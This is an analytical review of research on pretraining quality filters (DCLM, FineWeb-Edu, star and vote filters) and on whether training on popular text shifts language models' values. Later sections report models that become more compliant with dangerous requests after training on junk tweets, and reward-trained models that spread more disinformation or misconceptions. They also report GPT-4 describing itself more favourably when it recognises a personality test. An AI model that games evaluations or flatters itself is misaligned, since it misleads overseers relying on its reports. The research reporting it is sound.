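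Most of the gain from DCLM's classifier depends on finer features of a text than its topic and format. One of these seems to be the form of a question followed by an answer. *Gaperon* hid 35 documents made of test questions in a large collection and recorded where four classifiers ranked them. DCLM's classifier ranked every question from two well-known tests, one of exam knowledge and one of school mathematics, in the top 5 percent. The questions resemble the instructions and answers in the classifier's reference corpus, although nobody had upvoted them.

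In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the same kinds of examples as DCLM's and inspected the texts with the lowest and highest scores. Many texts to which it gave a 0 percent chance of being high quality were well written and resembled news articles. One listed the money and masks that fashion and beauty companies had donated during the Covid pandemic, so even a flattering text can get the lowest score if it has the wrong form. Many texts with a score of 100 percent were nonsense that looked like code or mathematics. Seo and colleagues suggest that news is common in the web pages that served as negative examples but nearly absent from question-and-answer collections, while OpenHermes contains plenty of code and mathematics. They were promoting a rival method and chose these cases because they were strange, so the cases don't give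 an error rate. But the low scores for news agree with WebOrganizer's count, in which news articles fall from 9.0 to 3.9 percent of the text under DCLM.

### Removing noise without finding the reference text

An ideal classifier's score compares a page's probability in the reference corpus with its probability in the crawl. A page can therefore rank highly because it is rare in the crawl, even if it isn't especially typical of the reference corpus. For this reason, Nait Saada and colleagues argue that the builders' usual explanation, that these filters select text like the reference corpus, is wrong.

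Suppose every million reference documents include 80 like page A and 30 like page B, and every million crawled pages include 40 like page A and 3 like page B. Page A's score is 80 / (80 + 40), or about 0.67, and page B's is 30 / (30 + 3), or about 0.91. A strict filter therefore drops page A and keeps page B, even though pages like A are more than twice as common in the reference corpus.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on crawled text selected by increasingly strict filters, which were based on several reference corpora. Scores on a science test generally rose as the filter tightened. If the filter had been selecting text like the reference corpus, the models should also have become steadily better at predicting the reference texts. With most reference corpora, they improved at first and then got worse as the filter tightened further. For two of the corpora, a strict enough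 filter made the model worse at predicting the reference texts than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

The researchers scored one of the reference corpora with its own classifier and split it into ten bands by score. Stricter filtering kept improving the models' predictions for the highest-scoring band and sharply worsened them for the lowest-scoring one. In effect, the classifier had also filtered the reference corpus, discarding the part that resembled ordinary web pages. That part is presumably worse on average, since the crawl contains so much poor text. This would explain how a filter can help a model without reproducing the text its builder admired.

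In another experiment, the researchers used a classifier to select the top 20 percent of the crawl. A model trained on this selection got 50.1 percent on the science test. The researchers then trained a second classifier with the selection as its reference corpus and kept only the top 1 percent of the text it scored. A model trained on that text got 53.8 percent, so the filtered text was better training material than the reference text used to define quality.

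Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the scores behave like a scale of quality. They reasoned that a model trained on cleaner text should sometimes predict dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text itself, because clean text is easier to learn from. The models mostly followed this pattern when the researchers made text dirtier by shuffling the words of some documents. The pattern disappeared when they used the classifier's scores to define clean and dirty. They conclude that the score has more to do with similarity of style or subject than with general quality.

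A classifier may even use the length of a page, and whether it favors short or long pages can depend on an incidental feature of its reference corpus. OpenOrca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, contains shorter documents than the crawl, and the classifier trained on it gave higher scores to shorter pages. One attempt to remove this bias by changing the lengths of the training examples failed, and only matching the lengths in the negative set worked. A classifier trained on a different reference corpus had no such preference, and the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier gave higher scores to longer student articles.

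These filters are best described as "removing noise" when they are lenient. News articles and most personal "about" pages are not noise, so a filter strict enough to discard most of them is selecting text by the styles and subjects that its classifier scores highly.

### Approved style and approved content

Counting votes keeps the pages that readers approved, whatever they look like, while a classifier keeps pages that resemble those, even if no reader would approve of them. For example, rewriting the tea review changed its classifier score even though no one liked it any better.

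Classifiers miss much of what the audience wanted because of how builders choose the negative examples. DCLM's classifier learned to tell winning ELI5 answers from ordinary web pages, not from losing answers. A losing answer to the same question is usually also a chatty explanation addressed to the reader, so it would probably score well too. The classifier can pick up what readers liked about the winner only if it shows in the wording and is rarer on the rest of the web. Similarly, a classifier that uses WebText as its standard compares links that reached 3 karma with the crawl, not with links that stopped at 1. Scoring the winning and losing answers to the same ELI5 questions would directly measure how much of the voters' preference the classifier captures, and would take very little work.

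The classifiers' scores agree only loosely with people's judgments. Li and colleagues had three people judge the quality of each of 499 random pages that had passed their rules and deduplication. All three agreed on only 281. The fastText classifiers ranked a page that the majority thought good above one that it thought bad about 73 percent of the time. The figure was about the same for the classifier that selected the best training text and the one that selected the worst. A language model prompted to judge quality matched people better, at about 82 percent, but was a poorer filter.

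A high score also doesn't rule out self-promotion. *propella-1* (2026), which presents a tool that rates documents on many separate properties, examined 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five quality tiers. The higher tiers were better on average, but even the "high" tier included pages with a commercial slant or little information, which a single score had not caught.

Whether filters select the kinds of self-presentation that audiences reward, the second link in the chain, depends on the filter. FineWeb-Edu's classifier works against this by removing much of the personal writing. DCLM's classifier increases the share of conversation and, slightly, of blogging, so it at least keeps material in which people try to make a good impression. Only by rating kept and dropped blogs on the same topics could we tell whether the kept ones present their authors more favorably.

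These classifiers can pass on a manner of writing to a model trained on the text they select. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favors something close to detached factual reporting, and DCLM's favors patient explanations that answer a question. Either manner can make a writer seem more authoritative or more helpful than they are, and a model could learn to give the same impression. This effect is narrower than the one in the original hypothesis, which was that readers' votes pass on a preference for people who look kind, modest or wronged.

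## Whether approved text makes better training data

Developers defend quality filters mainly by their results. They train models on differently filtered text, give them the same tests, and keep the filter whose model scores highest. This defence requires only that text chosen with the help of Reddit votes produces a more capable model, not that the voters have good taste.

### Four reference corpora

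Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments of this kind for DCLM. Their main measure, CORE, is an average over 22 tasks, such as answering school science questions, finding a fact in a passage, and choosing the most sensible continuation of a scene. Some tasks are easier to guess than others, so the researchers rescale the accuracy on each one:

centred accuracy = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

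Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. A model that gets 70 percent of four-option questions right scores (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. CORE is the average of the 22 results, given here out of 100.

To compare reference corpora, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on each and used it to keep the top-scoring 10 percent of the same crawled pages. For each filtered set, they trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 138 billion tokens. The row without a classifier comes from another of their experiments with the same training settings. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with four options per question, so guessing gets 25 percent.

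| Reference corpus for the classifier | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and upvoted ELI5 answers | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (the GPT-3 mix) | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages (OpenWebText2) | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Only one of the four classifiers scored higher on CORE than using no classifier. Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore how much scores vary from run to run, so the gap between 38.3 with no classifier and 37.5 with the GPT-3 mix may be random variation, but the two lowest scores are harder to explain that way. The best classifier's lead of 3.5 points over the GPT-3 mix is useful but modest. If every task had four options, it would be the difference between 55.8 and 53.1 percent correct.

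Reddit-linked pages, the corpus that depends most directly on votes, did worst. This is stronger evidence against the classifier than against the votes, because the model was trained on crawled pages with similar wording, not on the Reddit-linked pages themselves.

### The missing comparison

Half of the winning reference corpus consists of upvoted answers. The other half, OpenHermes, is synthetic text that nobody voted on. The comparison tests the two halves only together, so it can't show which one helped. The format could also explain the result, because the winning corpus, unlike the other three, consists largely of questions and instructions followed by answers.

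No part of the gain can be attributed to votes, because Li and colleagues did not test the answers that voters had passed over. Even a good result for ELI5 alone would not change that. A proper control would keep the questions and the OpenHermes half the same, and replace each winning answer with a low-scoring one of similar length. If a model trained on this selection also scored about 41, the votes would have added nothing. If it scored closer to 38, the votes would have accounted for some of the gain.

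The control would not take much compute. A training run at DCLM's 1.4-billion-parameter scale takes about 240 hours on a single Nvidia H100, and the ranking of datasets at that scale closely matches the ranking at 7 billion parameters.

At the smaller scale, a filter that didn't use votes also improved on unfiltered text. A perplexity filter based on Wikipedia, books and academic papers scored 29.0, compared with 27.5 for the unfiltered text. That is more than half the gain from the OpenHermes and ELI5 classifier, which scored 30.2.

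### Links and stars

Links are another form of approval, but they worked poorly as a filter in the PageRank test by Li and colleagues. Models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on one fifth of the pages, scored 26.1, 27.3, 26.6, 26.3 and 27.1 on CORE, in order from the most linked sites to the least. A model trained on a random sample of all five fifths scored 27.8.

The most linked sites produced the worst model. The mixed sample may have done best because it was more varied, since well-known and obscure sites probably cover different subjects. Some of the differences between models are small enough to be due to chance. The test also gives every page on a site the same score, so an abandoned profile on a famous site counts as well linked. The results are evidence against choosing text by how prominent its host site is, but we can infer little from them about links to individual pages,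 such as those in Wikipedia's references.

Programmers show approval of a project on GitHub by giving it a star. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) reports a survey in which 73 percent of developers said they consider a project's stars before using or contributing to it. Several builders of training sets had also used stars as a stand-in for code quality before Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *SantaCoder*.

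Researchers trained one model of 1.1 billion parameters on 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript, and another on only the 83 gigabytes from projects with at least 5 stars. Both models then wrote code for problems with hidden tests. The star-filtered model's estimated chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts was 3 to 6 percentage points lower in all three languages. It was also worse at restoring a missing line of code. In Java, it reproduced the line exactly 54 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the model trained on all the files. The gap was 4 points in JavaScript and 5 in Python.

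The star filter removed more than two thirds of the data. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the second saw each file about three times as often, and this repetition could explain why it did worse. Ben Allal and colleagues reply that it fell behind early in training, before repetition should have mattered much, and conclude that the starred code was also worse training material. Training a third model on a random 83 gigabytes would have tested this directly, but they did not do so.

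Stars may be a poor guide to code quality because people give them to whole projects. A popular app can contain clumsy code, and its star count doesn't measure the quality of any particular file. Some stars don't reflect approval either. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes a black market where start-ups buy stars to impress investors. Buying enough stars to meet a threshold of five would be cheap, although nobody knows how many projects with bought stars were in SantaCoder's data.

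### What people think will be useful

People don't vote or give stars to select training text, so they might select it better if that were their aim. Li and colleagues had 16 AI graduate students and professors rate 499 pages. They asked the raters which pages would be useful for training a language model and linked to a list of the tests the model should do well on. Their examples of good pages included a noodle recipe and a clumsy article on the pros and cons of travel guides. Their examples of bad pages included a church's telephone prayer schedule and an advertisement for a radio show about 1980s rock.

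Models trained on text selected by the prompted language model that agreed most with these judges scored about 28.5 on CORE, compared with more than 31 for several simple classifiers. Filters that agreed more with the judges tended to produce slightly better scores on one reasoning test but worse scores on a test of finding answers in a passage. On both tests, agreement with the judges accounted for less than 30 percent of the variation in scores.

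Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose too narrow a range of text. They didn't train a model on pages that people had picked, and 499 pages would be far too few, so their evidence comes from filters that resemble people's choices. The experts also predicted how useful pages would be, not how much readers would enjoy them. But if experts who know the tests can't reliably spot helpful pages, there is little reason to expect Reddit users to do so.

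### How much to throw away

A classifier can help when it removes a little text and do harm when it removes a lot. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found this for a classifier that compared pages with Reddit-linked ones. Gao applied GPT-3's selection rule to raw Common Crawl at six levels of strictness, which discarded from 41 to 93 percent of documents. For each level, a model of 1.3 billion parameters was trained on 40 gigabytes of the remaining text, so stricter filtering didn't reduce the amount of training data.

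Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter tightened, and on almost every task a looser filter did better than the strictest one. OpenAI had used an even stricter filter for GPT-3, discarding about 98.7 percent of the text.

Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Resemblance to Reddit-linked text may be a fair sign of quality among ordinary pages, but when a filter selects very strictly for it, it increasingly picks out superficial features. Gao checked this with a second classifier that recognises text resembling books. The share of book-like text stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. Neither kind of text is low quality, but both differ considerably from what people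 share on Reddit.

This may be why Reddit-linked pages did so badly as a reference corpus for DCLM. Other rules had already removed most of the junk, and the classifier then discarded 90 percent of what remained. Lighter filtering has worked better. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), quality filters that removed 10 percent or more of the C4 collection improved results by 1 to 6 percent in most categories of question answering. The exception was questions about books, where results got worse.

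The best amount to discard also depends on the builder's computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it, including one with DCLM's full recipe. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text. The smallest models did best on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample, although two of the three test collections consisted of educational or synthetic text, which should have favoured filtering. Larger models even benefited from extra pages with their words shuffled.

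For the whole 240-trillion-token pool, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake text filtered by heuristic rules at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They made no projection for DCLM's classifier. Filtering therefore still makes sense for builders as a way to save computing power. A model learns less per hour of training from the rejected pages, but that does not mean that they damage it.

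### Filters that suit the tests

In a longer run, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from their filtered dataset, with some code and mathematics added. It scored 64 percent on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent using 6.6 times as much computing power. The classifier also helped more when the training settings were better. At the 138-billion-token scale, it raised MMLU from about 25 percent, no better than guessing, to 38 percent. The ranking of datasets held up when the researchers changed the model's architecture. Developers who want a model that can answer exam questions have good reason to use this filter.

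But it is less clear that the filter finds better text in general. Nait Saada and colleagues tested their small models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. A classifier trained on about 2,250 of these questions picked out web pages that resembled them, and a model trained on those pages did better on the test than models trained on pages chosen using any other reference corpus. The researchers conclude that these classifiers are best seen as a way to bring training text closer to the tests.

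A filter can raise a model's test scores in two ways. It can favour pages on the subjects and in the formats that tests use, which is legitimate but may not help with much else. It can also favour pages that contain the test questions. *Gaperon* found that DCLM's classifier gave very high scores to leaked questions, so a strict filter could increase a model's exposure to the answers.

Leaked questions don't seem to explain DCLM's results, however. Li and colleagues searched their dataset for questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and deleted the ones they found. A model trained on the cleaned text scored slightly higher on both tests, rising from 51.8 to 52.7 percent on MMLU. A search can miss reworded questions, but if leaks had produced much of the gain, the scores should have dropped.

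*Gaperon* tried to avoid text tailored to tests by using a classifier that looked for accuracy, clarity, good grammar and general usefulness instead of educational value. The resulting models scored below most leading models of similar size on benchmarks. But when a language model judged how well they continued ordinary passages, early versions tended to beat their competitors in both French and English. The labels for the filter also came from a language model, so the judge and the filter may partly have favored the same qualities.

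The team then trained some versions on the benchmarks' own test questions. Those versions' scores rose to competitive levels, but their writing became moderately worse.

### What a higher score leaves out

None of the 22 CORE tasks measures a model's values. They test whether a model can recall a fact, make a valid deduction or predict a plausible next word. DCLM's full list of 53 tasks comes a little closer, with tests for social bias and one on identifying the moral of a fable, but a model can identify a moral without being inclined to follow it. Li and colleagues say their benchmark needs to expand its coverage of fairness and safety.

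Builders choose filters by these scores, so they can miss a filter's effect on a model's values. Suppose one reference corpus produces a model that readily admits mistakes and scores 40.5 on CORE, while another produces a model that makes excuses and scores 41. A builder who looks only at CORE would choose the second without noticing this difference, and would make the same choice if the second model were the more candid one. Better benchmark results are therefore not evidence that a filter leaves a model's values unchanged or that it shifts them towards flattering self-presentation.

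## What happens when a model is trained on popular posts

Researchers can test whether popular text changes a model's values by training copies of the model on popular and unpopular text, then testing the copies on more than knowledge. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this with Twitter posts in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They suspected that junk text causes lasting cognitive decline in language models, as endless scrolling is said to do in humans, and they also gave the models a personality test. The figures below come from the paper's October 2026 revision.

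### Short and popular against long and ignored

Xing and colleagues started with four already post-trained models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models. They continued pretraining each one on about 1.2 million tokens of tweets, going over the text three times. This damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, so they then trained each one on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. They also trained the original Llama model on the same examples without the tweets, so any difference between it and the Llama versions trained on tweets should come from the tweets.

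A tweet counted as junk if it had more than 500 interactions, such as likes, reposts and replies, and fewer than 30 tokens. Control tweets had no interactions and more than 100 tokens. Only 2.8 percent of the tweets in the collection had more than 500 interactions, and only 1.3 percent had more than 100 tokens. Popularity and length are weakly correlated. If they were unrelated, about 1.5 percent of all tweets would count as junk and 0.6 percent as controls. About a fifth of the control tweets were near-copies of one another, compared with 6 percent of the junk. Long, repetitive tweets that nobody responds to may well include a lot of spam and automated announcements.

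In a second version of the experiment, a GPT model sorted tweets by their content instead. Its instructions defined junk as conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam, very brief posts, and lifestyle posts that flaunt "personal success, exotic vacations, perfect relationships, or idealized appearances". Self-presentation directly affected which tweets the researchers chose only in this version.

### A personality test made of advice questions

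The personality test, TRAIT, comes from Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*. It is an alternative to questionnaires written for people, which ask for agreement with statements such as "I'm outgoing and sociable". Models refused roughly half of such questions when they could answer freely.

Lee and colleagues took 71 items from two human questionnaires. One covers the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other covers the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (impulsiveness with little empathy). GPT-4 expanded the items into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour and then into 8,000 everyday situations. In one, somebody takes walks to clear their mind, but they invited friends along and the walks are now sociable instead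 of peaceful. The model being tested chooses among four pieces of advice, two suited to a person high in the trait and two to a person low in it.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model's score is the percentage of its properly formatted answers that pick a high-trait option. Choosing at random would give a score of 50. A high psychopathy score means that the model often recommends the callous or reckless option, not that it describes itself as callous.

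Two psychology professionals correctly distinguished high-trait from low-trait options in 97.5 percent of a sample of 200 questions, so the options seem to reflect the intended traits. The models' answers are less dependable. When Lee and colleagues tested eight models, swapping the order of the options changed 28 percent of answers about the dark traits and 34 percent of those about the Big Five, while rewording the questions changed 17 and 25 percent. Questionnaires written for humans did worse overall, and averaging over about 1,000 questions per trait should cancel out some of this noise. But *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites evidence that personality measurements also shift with the earlier conversation, so a score may not predict how a model behaves in long exchanges.

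Scores can also change drastically without further training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes a model, labelled "Combined Unsafe", that scored low on all three dark traits in ordinary use. When its instructions included an invented word it had learned, all three scores rose to near the top of the scale. TRAIT measures how a model answers under particular conditions, and training may change how it answers by default without changing the other ways it can answer.

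### One dramatic result and three small ones

Each cell in this table lists the scores of the original model, the model trained on control tweets, and the model trained on junk, in that order.

| Model | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5, 21.9, 47.0 | 2.2, 39.7, 75.7 | 75.6, 75.3, 64.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.8, 14.2, 13.3 | 0.5, 0.3, 1.1 | 84.8, 84.7, 82.0 |
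| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 20.0, 19.9, 30.0 | 9.5, 4.4, 12.2 | 71.6, 75.1, 72.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.4, 12.0, 19.9 | 21.5, 0.8, 2.1 | 55.9, 81.8, 79.2 |

Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on popular tweets, but training on long tweets that nobody had liked produced about half of that rise, so popularity can't explain that half. Both kinds of tweets lowered Qwen 3 4B's score from 21.5 to about 1 or 2. The other two Qwen models' scores changed by a few points at most.

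The smaller effects were also more consistent across models. Agreeableness was lower in all four models after training on junk tweets than after training on control tweets, by 11 points in Llama and by 2 to 3 points in the others. Narcissism was higher after training on junk tweets in three of the four.

Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on mixtures of the two sets. If popular tweets caused the changes, more of them should generally have had a larger effect:

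| Share of junk in the tweets | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathy | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |

Agreeableness falls steadily, and narcissism rises mostly at the end. Psychopathy first drops by 10 points and then jumps by 45. These figures come from the paper's appendix, but the main table has different figures for every model trained on any control tweets. The half-junk model, for example, scores 29.4 for psychopathy in the appendix and 57.2 in the main table. The difference may come from a second training run or from an error, but either way that score is uncertain by nearly 30 points. There appears to be no independent replication that could show which figure is right.

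Llama's scores after training on the control tweets may partly reflect damage to its earlier post-training. According to Lee and colleagues, post-training tends to make models more agreeable and conscientious, and lowers their extraversion, openness and dark traits. The tweet training reversed several of these changes. Llama's openness rose from 52.5 to 69.9, its extraversion rose from 26.4 to 44.3, and its psychopathy also rose. But agreeableness and conscientiousness hardly moved and narcissism fell, so damage to post-training would explain only part of the pattern.

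The phrasing of training text can also shift personality scores. In *Experiences Build Characters* (2026), a model scored high on agreeableness after continual pretraining on scientific and mathematical text, which nobody had selected for kindness. The paper's explanation is that the imperative sentences in such text lead the model to treat reasoning as a cooperative activity.

### Shorter answers or weaker reasoning

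The effect on reasoning looks better supported. On a set of hard school science questions, the original Llama got 77.2 percent right when asked to think step by step. The version trained on control tweets got 72.1 percent, and the version trained on junk got 57.2 percent. All three Qwen models also scored 4 to 7 points lower after training on junk than after training on control tweets.

In three quarters of its mistakes, the junk-trained Llama answered without reasoning first. When Xing and colleagues asked the same questions without requesting step-by-step reasoning, the gap between the control and junk versions shrank from 15 points to less than 5. Much of the loss may therefore come from a habit of answering briefly, which a model would learn from tweets of under 30 tokens. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reviews evidence that lost performance need not mean lost knowledge,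 since a different prompt or a few old examples can sometimes restore the performance.

Xing and colleagues tested this explanation and think the damage goes beyond formatting. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answers made its results worse. Criticism from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, eventually reduced skipped reasoning to about its original level, but it also supplied some of the missing facts and logic. Increasing the final training from 5,000 to 50,000 instruction examples still left the model 17 points below the original. These results make it less likely that the problem is only formatting, though a habit can be hard to remove even when no knowledge has been lost.

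### Popularity, length and ordinary tweets

The junk tweets differed from the controls in both popularity and length, so Xing and colleagues repeated the comparison with each property alone. For popularity, they compared tweets that had more than 500 interactions with tweets that had none, whatever their length. The long-text test asks a model to find or combine facts in a passage of about 4,000 tokens. The harm score, from GPT-4o, measures how far a model goes along with dangerous requests. The table gives the difference between the junk and control versions of Llama:

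| Difference between the two sets of tweets | Reasoning | Long-text test | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −17.6 | −19.5 | +11.2 |

Popularity does more of the damage to reasoning, and length does more of the damage to safety. The two effects are not additive. The harm score rose less when the tweets differed in both popularity and length than when they differed only in length. The control tweets in the combined comparison had already raised the score to 77.6, compared with 61.2 for the long tweets in the length comparison.

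Xing and colleagues give no personality scores for either comparison. The rise in narcissism and psychopathy could therefore come entirely from training on short tweets, and the experiment can't show that popularity contributed. Running TRAIT on models they had already trained would have largely answered the question.

The revised paper also includes two more ordinary comparisons for Llama. One version was trained on randomly chosen tweets and the other on web pages from the C4 collection:

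| Text used for continual pretraining | Reasoning | Long-text test | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Control tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Web pages from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Junk tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Random tweets are the best comparison for judging a filter, because they are what a builder would get without one. Training on random tweets alone produced more than two thirds of the gap between control and junk tweets on the long-text test and the harm score, and about a third of the gap in reasoning. Choosing short, popular tweets instead further worsened results by about 10 points in reasoning and 5 or 6 on the other two measures. The paper reports no personality scores for these versions either.

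Text from other social media sites can shift a model in a similar way. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) describes models that write replies to toxic messages. Further training on Reddit text multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7, although the researchers did not choose the text for its popularity.

### The wrong direction for a flattering self

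After training on popular tweets, Llama became less agreeable and recommended callous options more often. If training on popular text passes on writers' efforts to be liked, the model should instead have seemed kinder and more modest than those writers really are.

The tweets' emotional tone is a likely reason. Xing and colleagues ran classifiers on 5,000 tweets from each set. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative sentiment averaged 0.175 in the junk tweets and 0.058 in the control tweets. The junk tweets also scored slightly higher for anger, insults and toxicity. Angry posts tend to get more attention on Twitter, so a model trained on popular posts has more angry text to imitate.

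The junk tweets also used "I", "me" and similar words about four times as often as the control tweets. In TRAIT, narcissism includes grandiosity, entitlement and a sense of superiority, so a model that imitated boastful people might well score higher on it. If so, Llama's rise from 21.9 to 47.0 would reflect self-promotion in the tweets and partly support the hypothesis.

The second version of the experiment counts against this reading. Its junk category explicitly included tweets from people who flaunt their success and perfect relationships. Llama scored slightly lower for narcissism after training on that junk (20.9) than after training on the matching control tweets (24.2), and higher for agreeableness (82.0 against 70.6). Psychopathy still rose, from 25.8 to 46.1. The higher agreeableness is closer to what the hypothesis predicts, but the category included conspiracy theories and spam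 as well as boasts, and any of the three could have caused it.

TRAIT alone can't show whether a model's self-presentation has become more or less flattering, because it was designed to avoid asking models about themselves. A model could recommend callous choices and still describe itself as warm and humble. To detect a more flattering self-presentation, researchers would have to compare what a model chooses with how it describes itself.

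### Five hundred interactions and three votes

Reddit users can vote against a post, but every interaction on X counts in a tweet's favour. If 400 people like a tweet and 200 reply that it is cruel, it has 600 interactions and passes the popularity threshold. If the same people voted on it on Reddit, 400 for and 200 against, it would get about 200 points.

In the study by Epstein and colleagues, X users' likes matched their own values and their replies did not, but replies were rare. The 500 interactions may therefore be mostly likes, which would make them closer to a measure of approval. Xing and colleagues did not separate likes from replies. Training one model on tweets with many likes and few replies, and another on tweets with few likes and many replies, would test whether approval and engagement have different effects.

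Xing and colleagues note that a poorly written post can become popular simply because an influential account published it, which further complicates the comparison. Their popular tweets may contain more writing by celebrities, politicians and large organisations, and their unpopular tweets more by ordinary people and automated accounts. Comparing popular and unpopular tweets from the same accounts would remove most of this problem.

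Even a clean result for tweets would apply only loosely to the filters used in pretraining. A threshold of 500 interactions is far stricter than WebText's 3 points of karma, and it applies to the tweet itself rather than to a link. The junk tweets also made up all the text in a late stage of training. In ordinary pretraining, such posts would be mixed with trillions of tokens of other material, and full post-training would follow. Xing and colleagues say they did not set out to simulate pretraining from scratch.

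The effect also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. At the study's usual rate, the junk version of Llama scored 18.7 points below the control version on the long-text test. At a tenth of that rate, the gap was 4.3 points. Later training can also reduce effects on personality. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied how text about AI in the training data affects models, found that post-training removed most of the changes in dark-trait scores.

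### Likes and votes as a reward

Other researchers have used an audience's choices as a reward. The model produces its own text, and training makes text that scores well more likely. Repeating this can push the model towards whatever wins approval, even beyond anything people have written. A pretraining filter only selects which existing text the model learns to predict, so its effect should usually be weaker.

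In *PopALM*, Yu, Li and Xu (2024) trained models to predict the most-liked replies to news events on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. A separate model learned to predict which of two replies to the same post had more likes, and its predictions supplied the reward. Yu, Li and Xu treat a like as a sign of agreement, but warn that like counts are noisy because they also depend on the author and the time of posting. They tested how well the models predicted popular replies, but not what values the models expressed.

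In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for harmful side effects. Two models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people who chose between pairs of these texts. In the simpler of two methods, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to reproduce it. This resembles a filter, except that the model wrote the text and the audience was artificial.

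With this method, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.0 percent for a Qwen model. A second method, which also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, raised it to 4.8 percent. For a Llama model, the share fell from 7.8 percent to 6.6 percent with the first method and 5.5 percent with the second. False or misleading product claims became slightly more common in both models. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the changes may be unrelated to what the audience liked.

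Scott and Roberts (2026) used Reddit votes in *KARMA*, so their reward is the closest of the three to the approval behind WebText. They trained a small model on about 360,000 comments to predict whether a comment would get at least 40 percent of the score of the comment it replied to. It was right 71 percent of the time. They then used its predictions to reward six other models, once on ordinary chatbot conversations and once on Reddit conversations.

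With ordinary conversations, toxicity fell in five of the six models, while scores on a test of resisting common misconceptions fell in all six. General knowledge barely changed, so the models had probably not just forgotten facts. More polite but less accurate text fits the hypothesis much better than Llama's callous advice did. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself reduces accuracy, and say that the loss occurred in every condition. But in their results for Reddit conversations, truthfulness improved in three of the six models. They also did not test a reward unrelated to votes, so the reinforcement learning itself may have caused part of the loss.

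## Values and self-presentation in trained models

Fully trained assistant models show at least one behavior that looks like approval-seeking. They describe themselves more favorably when the questions obviously come from a personality test. Researchers have measured this effect well, but finding which stage of training causes it is harder.

### A test that models recognise

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, had eight models rate the 100 statements of a standard Big Five personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. People generally admire high scores on four of the traits and low scores on neuroticism. The researchers varied how many statements a model saw at once, from 1 to 20, and started a new session for each batch. A batch of twenty is clearly from a personality test, which is hard to tell from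 a single statement. If a model's answers were stable, batch size would not affect them.

For GPT-4, it made a large difference:

| Trait | Score, one statement at a time | Score, twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
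| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five traits moved in the admired direction, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. If human scores follow a bell curve, an average person who changed that much would be ahead of about 88 percent of people. Among the other models, going from one statement to ten moved Llama 3 by 0.98 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by 0.18.

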